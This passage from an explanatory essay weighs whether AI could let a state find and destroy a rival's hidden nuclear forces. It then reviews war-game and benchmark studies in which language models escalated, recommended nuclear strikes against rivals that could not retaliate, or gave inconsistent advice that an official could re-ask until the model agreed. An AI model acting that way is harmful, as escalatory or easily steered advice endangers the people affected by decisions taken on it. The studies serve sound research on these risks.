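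Lieber and Press think that hardening, concealment and large numbers all protect nuclear weapons less well than they used to. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 the figure was about 90 per cent. At that rate, if warheads fail independently, aiming two at each of 200 silos would leave two silos intact on average. Radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing make it easier to find weapons that move, and arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to find. Lieber and Press still think the strongest countries can protect their forces, but they expect weaker ones to struggle.

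Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, add that experts have underestimated before how well a country can find its rival's forces. In the 1950s, American intelligence was flying spy planes over the Soviet Union and had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from there. Most analysts at RAND, including Wohlstetter, still believed that the United States did not know where many Soviet air bases were. Long and Green think that analysts later made the same mistake about submarines and mobile missiles. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

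Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani gave the opposite answer in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and explained it at length in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. AI may help with each of these, but the attacker would have to succeed at almost everything at once, on the first attempt and without a rehearsal, against a rival that has been preparing for years.

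Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. He also suspects that no computer, however advanced, could solve some of the search problems. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

### How close to perfect must an attacker be?

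Suppose that a state has 40 mobile launchers, and that an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent against each one. Success means spotting the launcher, recognising it, tracking it, aiming at it and destroying it. An attacker that was 98 per cent reliable at each of those five steps would destroy only 90 per cent of the launchers.

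These figures support Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but they assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', and the launchers in one force share vehicles, training, radio habits and codes. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has broken the code in which all the crews report their positions. Its chance of destroying each launcher is 99 per cent if it has broken the code and 81 per cent if it has not. The average is still 90 per cent, but the chance that no launcher survives rises from 1.5 to 33 per cent.

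A weakness shared across the attacker's sensors hurts the attacker instead. Suppose an attacker expects a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of its rival's 40 launchers, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival can blind or fool its satellites, which would cut that rate to 50 per cent. The chance of destroying every launcher falls only from 67 to 60 per cent. But the chance that about 20 launchers survive is now one in ten, whereas with independent failures the chance of even three surviving was below 1 per cent.

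AI could make shared weaknesses more common, both in the hidden force and in the search for it. A single model that processes all the data might detect a habit that every crew has and no analyst had spotted. It might also make the same mistake about every launcher.

People disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy says most academics think an attack that destroys 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons is pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long been to limit the damage if war comes, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered a programme to develop the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles, according to an official history that Long and Green cite. Destroying that share of 40 launchers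 would leave 10 to 20.

### Missiles on the road

A mobile launcher is hard to disguise at close range. The Soviet Topol, which the Americans called the SS-25, weighed more than 100 tons and travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. An attacker still has to distinguish the launcher from ordinary heavy traffic and then track it until a warhead arrives.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how many warheads an attacker needs to destroy a mobile launcher if it knows the launcher's location when it fires. A missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within about 9 kilometres. Li assumed that one 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.9 kilometres, and that the area has China's average density of roads. The attacker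 then needs 8 warheads to cover all the roads within the launcher's reach, or 16 if the road network is very dense. If the launcher moves at 20 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs 2 to 4 warheads, and if it moves at 90, the attacker needs 40 to 80.

Li assumed that China would have 20 such launchers. American submarines then carried 1,632 warheads of this type, enough to destroy all 20 launchers even if they drove away at the highest speed. Because the launchers could not escape by driving away once an attack had begun, they would survive only if the attacker had already lost track of them.

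The same formula shows how quickly a sighting goes out of date. These figures are for a launcher that keeps moving at 40 kilometres an hour on average roads.

| Age of the last sighting when the attacker fires | Distance the launcher could have gone by impact | Warheads needed per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 km | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 16 km | 24 |
| 1 hour | 49 km | about 230 |
| 2 hours | 89 km | about 740 |

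If the sightings were an hour old, an attack on 20 launchers would take about 4,500 warheads, more than the roughly 3,000 that the United States then had on all its long-range missiles. An attacker using conventional weapons would need to know each launcher's position almost exactly, because those weapons have a much smaller lethal radius.

Commercial satellites do not yet observe any one place often enough to target a mobile missile unit. A 2022 study in *Science & Global Security*, cited in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, found that commercial radar satellites observe a place in the northern hemisphere about every two hours or less on average, and optical satellites every six hours or less. That is often enough to learn where a unit usually goes.

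Li also tested whether a planned American system of 21 radar satellites could watch launchers continuously. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it can pick out a moving vehicle because motion slightly changes the frequency of the reflected signal. Each satellite could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over, so following a two-hour drive would take about nine satellites in turn. The radar would lose any vehicle moving slower than 2.4 kilometres an hour, and it would have a blind spot almost directly beneath each satellite. Three-storey buildings beside the road would hide a launcher whenever the satellite was less than 51 degrees above the horizon. Li estimated that the system would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher on a road lined with such buildings, slightly more on a road between steep hills, and almost none on a road lined with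 trees.

The United States never built that system. MacDonald (2021) simulated several other systems in his MIT doctoral thesis and found that tracking mobile launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. In the late 1990s, American officials had expected 24 satellites to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. MacDonald also found that a defender could defeat such a system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he added that other scholars had underestimated mobile missiles by assuming that their crews would operate them badly.

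Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites. The United States also listened to radio traffic, and Soviet mobile missile units seem to have used their radios fairly often. According to a Russian officer who cited Western press reports, American intelligence located the rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in the 1980s by intercepting coded exchanges between the trains and their headquarters. Safety rules can add to this traffic. FPRI's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that most countries keep the warheads and their crews apart from the missiles, so more vehicles have to coordinate.

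The best-known attempt to find mobile missiles in wartime failed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers and could not confirm destroying any. Long and Green think this is weak evidence about nuclear missiles. The United States had not studied the Scud force beforehand, and the Iraqi crews received their orders by landline and courier. The Scud weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, and coalition pilots took few risks to find it because it was inaccurate and carried a conventional warhead. The pilots were also dropping conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to a target than a nuclear warhead does to destroy it.

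Several of these points also weaken Long and Green's argument. A government that fears being tracked can use landlines and couriers, as the Iraqis did, although its orders would then travel more slowly. If a hunt depends on years of study, a defender can undo some of that work by changing its routes and codes.

AI would help most with data that governments already collect but do not have enough analysts to read. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. AI could also combine an old sighting with a radio signal, the position of a fuel tanker and a map of the bridges that can bear a launcher's weight. If this ruled out nine tenths of the roads, the attacker in Li's example would need about 23 warheads instead of 230 when the sighting is an hour old. This is one of the strongest arguments for the first answer, because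 these methods require no new satellites.

Defenders have many countermeasures, most of them low-tech. They can hang netting over roads, move launchers at night or under cloud, hide them in tunnels, and build decoys. If each of 40 launchers had four convincing decoys, an attacker that needed 24 warheads per vehicle would need 4,800 warheads instead of 960. In a crisis, defenders could also jam or shoot down satellites, although that would be provocative. Ifri (2024), a French research institute, writes that new technology is improving concealment and the disruption of sensors as well as the sensors themselves.

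Published studies so far suggest that nuclear forces are easier to hide than to find, at least with radar from space. That could soon be tested, as the US Space Force expected to start launching satellites designed to track moving ground targets as soon as 2028, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

### Submarines

The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and radar and light hardly penetrate it, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern missile submarines make very little noise. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

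A submarine moves slowly, so a sighting stays useful for longer than it would on land. Half an hour after a sighting, a submarine travelling at 5 knots is within about 5 kilometres of where it was seen. After a day, it could be anywhere in an area larger than England. An attacker would therefore have to follow each submarine closely for weeks, or find all of them again just before the attack.

The US Navy once came close to doing this. Microphones on the sea floor could pick up Soviet submarines from hundreds of miles away, because sound at a certain depth bends back and forth without fading much. The early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to come within range of the United States. American attack submarines waited for them there and sometimes followed one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided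 with the submarines they were following. Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in shallow waters near home, protected by the fleet. The Americans adapted by towing long arrays of microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet naval cables on the sea floor. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled being "very comfortable" that the Navy could do something quite serious to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

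This history shows that submarines can be vulnerable for years while outside experts call them safe. It is less useful for predicting the future of today's submarines, because Soviet submarines at the time were noisy and had to use a narrow passage. American submarines sail straight into the open ocean, and the GAO found in 1993 that they were virtually impossible to detect. Snyder and Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines had become vulnerable.

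A navy could use AI to search for submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, the small magnetic disturbances caused by a steel hull, and perhaps the slight wake that satellites might detect on the surface. Underwater drones could carry more sensors to more places, but they have limited endurance and can't easily send messages without revealing their position. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters where the rival could destroy them. The rival can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also use networks of sensors to guard the waters where their submarines patrol.

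Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. An attacker that missed even one could face devastating retaliation, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

### Command links

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. It would have to find command posts and break into communications, then keep both out of action until it had dealt with the remaining weapons, which might take an hour for launchers and much longer for submarines.

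Some command posts, such as the bunkers 700 metres underground that Lalwani mentions, are hard to destroy even if the attacker knows where they are. AI might help an attacker track command vehicles and aircraft. Winter-Levy thinks the greatest uncertainty is about cyberattacks, where AI could help an intruder find flaws in a rival's networks. He suggests that even a short delay caused by such an attack might give the attacker time to find more launchers.

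According to one account that Long and Green cite, the United States once discovered a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let it block orders from the high command to the missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw later. An attacker relying on a similar flaw today could not test it on the real network without risking discovery, and would not know whether the rival had recently fixed it.

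Governments can use separate networks with different software, keep some non-digital equipment, and use AI to search their own systems for flaws. They can also arrange for retaliation without an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose. A successful attack on the command links might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it.

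### Missile defence

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect search. Kent warned that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the weapons that survived a first strike.

The defender has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track the missiles, pick out the warheads and hit them. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* lists the same steps and says sensors are essential to the system but neglected. The hardest task is telling warheads from decoys, because in space light decoys follow the same path as heavy warheads.

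According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. Suppose four of the 40 launchers survive, each fires one warhead, and the interceptors fail independently. With 11 interceptors for every warhead, the defence would stop all four more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each warhead came with ten perfect decoys, there would be only one interceptor for each of the 44 objects, and the chance of stopping all four warheads would fall to 9 per cent. A single submarine with 200 warheads would overwhelm the system without decoys.

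If AI could reliably recognise the decoys, the defence in this example would be back above 99.9 per cent. Winter-Levy doubts that it could. A model would need good data on the decoys, and the rival has good reason to hide them or to stage misleading missile tests. Attackers can also send missiles from unexpected directions or strike the defences first. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that would avoid missile defences.

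The alternative is to use space-based interceptors to hit missiles just after launch, before they release decoys. President Trump's Golden Dome programme includes such interceptors. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a system would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of them, depending on the threat, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The number depends heavily on how long the target missile's engines burn. The interceptors gradually fall out of orbit, so the owner has to keep replacing them. Stein and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily adopt effective countermeasures.

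### An attack without warning

Govind Pimpale combines these possibilities into the fullest case that AI could make a disarming strike possible. A shorter version appeared in June 2026 as *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He imagines that in the mid-2030s either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI and uses it to make satellites, interceptors and guidance systems far cheaper. He thinks a large enough lead could, within two to five years, give that country the ability to disarm its rival.

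Pimpale's most important point is that an attacker striking without warning in peacetime would have to find only the few missile submarines that most countries have at sea. Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrison, at known locations, where the arguments about netting and tree-lined roads do not apply. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need more than 15 to assess the attack and order a reply.

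The point is a good one, and similar to Wohlstetter's complaint about bombers on their airfields. But the long-known remedy is to keep more of the force dispersed every day. The rest of the plan depends on missile defence, which Pimpale says makes it viable, and he has in mind about 100,000 interceptors in space. A rival would see them going up and have years to respond. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI could develop new weapons faster than its rival could counter them. That may be true of designing weapons, but the rival might only need to dig tunnels and send its launchers out more often.

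### Small arsenals and large ones

Larger forces are much harder to destroy completely. An attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 60 per cent chance of destroying every launcher in a force of 10. The chance falls to 13 per cent for a force of 40 and to less than one in 25,000 for a force of 200.

Small nuclear powers often have other disadvantages. North Korea has few roads on which to hide launchers and weak air defences, and Long and Green think American stealth drones could watch launchers in such a country almost continuously. The think tank CSIS reports that North Korean missile bases are mostly in narrow dead-end valleys, with underground shelters for the launchers. The shelters hide how many launchers are inside, but a valley with one way out is easy to watch. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, usually with only one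 on patrol, so a rival trying to locate them would mainly need to follow that one submarine.

Lieber and Press conclude that further arms cuts could be dangerous, because they leave fewer targets while non-nuclear ways of attacking them improve. Kent would have agreed in part. He thought the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the total number. For example, 50 launchers on the road may be safer than 200 in garrison. But if sensors improve until no type is reliably hidden, the total becomes more important.

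China's build-up is consistent with this reasoning, although it probably has several causes. Li assumed about 20 mobile intercontinental missiles in 2007. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China's deployed warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

### What the fear of being found can do

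If a government thinks its forces may have become visible, it may respond long before anyone knows whether they have. It might send its launchers out earlier in a crisis, let junior commanders fire without an order, adopt launch on warning, or build more weapons. Each of these makes a disarming strike harder, but most also make accidents more likely. Even driving launchers faster, which helps a lot in Li's calculation, means moving heavy vehicles carrying nuclear missiles at speed on ordinary roads. Radio silence hides a crew's position but makes it harder to tell the crew that an alarm was false.

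A government's confidence in its ability to retaliate matters most, as Horowitz argued about automation. AI could make that confidence harder to maintain, because a rival can improve its analysis of data it already collects without building anything visible. Winter-Levy thinks this could open windows of vulnerability that the threatened state doesn't know about. Secrecy can also cause fear when there is no real danger, because a state cannot see that its rival has failed to make a breakthrough.

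Long and Green describe how this might work in a crisis. Leaders who have watched a rival spend heavily for years on finding their missiles may suspect that it thinks a first strike could work. The rival may see the launchers dispersing and think it is about to lose its chance to find them. In Kent's terms, both would be comparing the costs of going first and second, but using guesses for the numbers.

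It is hard to agree with Lieber and Press that the United States should improve its ability to attack nuclear forces. They argue that restraint would gain little because militaries need better sensors and precise weapons for conventional war, and these will threaten nuclear forces anyway. They are probably right about the technology, but a programme openly aimed at a rival's last hidden missiles would frighten the rival more than a general improvement in sensors would. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are correct, such a programme would also never make a first strike safe.

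### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful evidence would be a record of how often, and for how long, an attacker knew the position of every missile submarine and launcher at once. An average detection rate is much less informative, as the example of 40 launchers shows. The record would also have to come from periods when the crews were trying to hide, and ideally from a crisis, when they would change their habits.

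Governments can collect some of this evidence by hunting their own forces in exercises. Outside researchers could test part of the problem by using commercial satellites to try to follow lorries of the right size on roads with trees and buildings, while the drivers try to avoid being tracked. This test would improve on Li's geometry, but it would leave out secret sensors and intercepted radio traffic.

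Both sides have good reasons to keep the rest secret. A rival that learned its submarines could be followed would soon change their routes or run them more quietly, and a state that admitted its own submarines were easy to follow would invite an attack. Censors have removed both pages on the effort against mobile missiles from the American intelligence history that Long and Green used.

A country's behaviour can provide some clues about whether its hidden forces can be found. In the 1980s many civilian analysts doubted that the US Navy could threaten Soviet submarines near their home ports, but the Soviet Union, which had a spy ring inside the Navy, acted as though the threat was serious. Analysts today might watch whether Russia and China start keeping more launchers out of garrison, lay more sensors around their submarine bases, or go back to couriers and landlines. But a government would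 also do these things if it only feared that its forces could be found.

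## Does AI in nuclear decisions make escalation more likely?

A government can start a war on bad advice even if its forces are well hidden. Defence ministries are already exploring the use of large language models in planning, and researchers have begun to test how such models behave in nuclear crises and how people respond to AI. The models use nuclear weapons in nearly every game in some experiments and almost never in others. Much of this difference comes from the rules and instructions the models are given. Nobody has yet measured whether leaders with an AI adviser escalate more than leaders without one, which is the most important question.

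### Models that play leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model run eight imaginary countries at once. For 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. In the prompts, the researchers gave the countries goals that sometimes conflicted and told them their actions would have real consequences. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations: a quiet start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

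GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. When the simulation began quietly, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For GPT-3.5, this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks in each two-week simulation, because its countries took so many actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and noted that other prompts could have made the countries more or less aggressive.

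In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partially replicated the quiet version with one small model. They added fewer than 50 words asking it to write down some ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear attacks fell to zero. The fall in the score is the stronger evidence, because the ten original runs included only about six nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But if 50 words can reduce escalation, a careless or hawkish official could presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily.

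In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a much more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players predicted the rival's next move, announced an action, and then chose their real one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population. Whenever a player acted at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push its action up to three steps higher.

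At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of nuclear attack on cities. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No player chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain these models. The rules of the game probably contributed a lot to this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession therefore lost territory even if its rival did not escalate. A threat against cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both players a reason to use one. A nuclear strike weakened both sides' forces, but the scoring did not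 count the people it would kill. The models could not see the numbers behind these rules, but they could see how the territory changed after each turn.

The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation, the situation Kent wanted survivable forces to prevent. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war only once, in that scenario.

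GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when there was a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Powell's proof that a crisis can be completely stable relied on a last turn on which a government would rather back down than strike. In these games, however, a player that was behind on the last turn lost if it backed down, so it risked little by trying a nuclear attack. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the deadline.

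The rules alone do not explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game.

### Models that give advice

Advising a president is a different task for a model from playing one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a game. The country had nuclear weapons and its rival had none. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and that there would be no retaliation, but did not mention civilians. Five of the models recommended a nuclear strike in at least two thirds of runs in every version, including those in which the country was certain to win without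 one.

The other models launched less readily, and the language they worked in affected their decisions. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write all the analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When the added instruction was to write it in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are large, and few people writing a prompt would expect an instruction about language to affect a decision about nuclear weapons.

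This experiment provides little evidence about crisis stability, because the rival cannot retaliate and so nobody has a reason to fear a first strike. It is closer to a test of whether a model will hold back without being instructed to.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role. They asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

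GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Make one final move, in English, against a rival that could not retaliate | 90 of 90 runs |
| Play a long crisis with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Play a long crisis without a deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Recommend one of five options in a written scenario | under 2% of answers |

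The rows are not strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a written question offers only one. Still, the model's behaviour depends on what it has to do, so an official who saw only the first row would wrongly think it was recklessly aggressive, and one who saw only the last would wrongly think it was safe.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be sensible.

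The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has about a two in three chance of getting that advice at least once. Someone who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommended it.

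### Models and experts in the same war game

The rates for models are hard to judge without knowing what people would do. People also sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a set of games with officers, officials and academics in which some groups could attack the rival's nuclear command network through a cyber weakness. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

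Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the most direct comparison. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams recommended a response to the first confrontation, and then another after an AI-enabled American weapon had killed Chinese sailors by mistake. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams playing the same game. The game had 21 possible actions and, according to Jensen and colleagues, no nuclear ones.

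GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The comparison included only 48 human teams and could easily have missed moderate differences, so these numbers may overstate the agreement. The models were not consistently more escalatory than the experts. They were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon to choose targets.

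Some of the stranger results are more worrying than the averages. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation with China. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the simulated teams did, and their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Davis hoped that arguments among real advisers would stop a frightened leader from acting on a dangerous idea, but a simulated team that always agrees would not provide that check.

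Companies have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones, and the larger experiments of 2026 had no human players. It is therefore unknown whether current models escalate more or less than experts in the same crisis.

### How much do people rely on the advice?

Bad advice does harm mainly when people follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did identification tasks in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

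If leaders follow the same pattern, the riskiest time may be when they have used AI enough to be impressed by it but not enough to have seen it fail. Horowitz expects a similar pattern as a technology matures.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group judged AI more accurately and was less likely to rely on it too much. This suggests that training can help, but a president may have had no such training. People can also learn from an identification task because it has a right answer, whereas they often cannot check in time whether a rival is bluffing. Overreliance by individuals is only one of the risks the study describes, because senior officers could adopt a flawed system that its operators then use exactly as intended.

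### Letting a machine make the threat

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival. This could be a new move in the contest of resolve that Powell modelled, in which each side raises the risk of war and waits for the other to give in. Schelling called such a move a "threat that leaves something to chance", and compared the two sides to mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both.

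In Payne's games, the accident rule made every nuclear-level action a threat of this kind, and such threats seldom worked. The rival de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 such actions.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation would make a nuclear threat more convincing. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. In one form of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. The respondents were 800 members of the British public in one study, about 1,060 in a second, and 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both forms.

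In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by about 12 percentage points, and raised the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin from 11 to 20 per cent. In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that the computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

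The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine was in control, yet they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a machine was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz use these results to warn that a government could use automation aggressively. For example, a Russian government that had just invaded Estonia could use something like the Soviet Perimeter system to keep NATO out, since a computer does not weigh the consequences of a launch unless somebody programs it to. They write that the automated threats in their experiment were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Among the MPs, the group closest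 to leaders in the experiment, automated threats increased willingness to back down but were not more credible.

The link to Schelling is also fairly loose. A machine that works perfectly leaves nothing to chance, because it will certainly launch if the rival crosses the line. It resembles another of his examples, in which a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the car. The element of chance is that the machine might launch by mistake.

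The possibility of an accidental launch weakens the threat, since a rival has less reason to give in if the machine might launch anyway. The MPs put the chance of an accidental launch by the automated system at 28 per cent even if NATO did nothing. By their estimates, giving in would have reduced the danger by only 11 points, from 39 to 28 per cent, compared with 12 points if Putin was in control. In the first public study, automation raised the estimated chance of an accident by about 13 points, as much as it raised the chance of a deliberate response. Giving in to the machine would therefore have reduced the danger no more than giving in to Putin. People still backed down more when facing the machine, so they were probably responding to something other than this calculation.

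The experiment also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to its rivals, and it could secretly keep a way to cancel the launch. Survey respondents, even MPs, also know that nobody will die if they choose to defy the threat.

### What a better experiment would measure

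The studies of models and of people both point to the danger of an exchange of nuclear threats. The models in the 2026 benchmark recommended threats far more often than nuclear use. Explicit nuclear threats made both the British public and the MPs less willing to defend Estonia, so a leader could have some reason to follow advice to make them. But when the models played each other, threats usually led to more escalation. Two governments that took such advice could end up in the kind of spiral Bracken described, even if neither was ever advised to use a nuclear weapon.

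To find out whether this would happen, researchers would have to test people and models together. They could give teams of officials the same crisis and randomly assign each team an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. They would record what the teams decided as well as what the model recommended. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong, to test whether the teams notice. The rules should also allow concessions to succeed and penalize nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to test the complete systems that governments use, including their instructions and documents, because a complete system may behave differently from the model inside it.

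Such an experiment would have to be large. If 10 per cent of teams without AI used nuclear weapons and 20 per cent of teams with AI did, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With teams the size of those in the game about Taiwan, that means nearly 1,800 experts in total. Measuring smaller steps that teams take more often, such as alerts and threats, would be more practical.

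Even a very good experiment would not reproduce the fear people feel in a real crisis, and no government has gone through a nuclear crisis with an AI system advising it. The closest case on the public record is the false intelligence report of 2026 that sent American aircraft towards a Chinese ship. Governments could learn more from such incidents if they recorded what the model produced, who read it and what prompted someone to check it.

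## Can AI be limited by agreement, as missiles were?

Between 1987 and 1993 Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy thousands of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. Missiles were easier to limit because, unlike AI models, they are large, few and hard to mistake for anything else. But the chips that train AI models come from a few factories, and some researchers think governments could limit AI by tracking them. So far the United States and China have agreed only on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons and a plan to talk.

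### What the agreements changed

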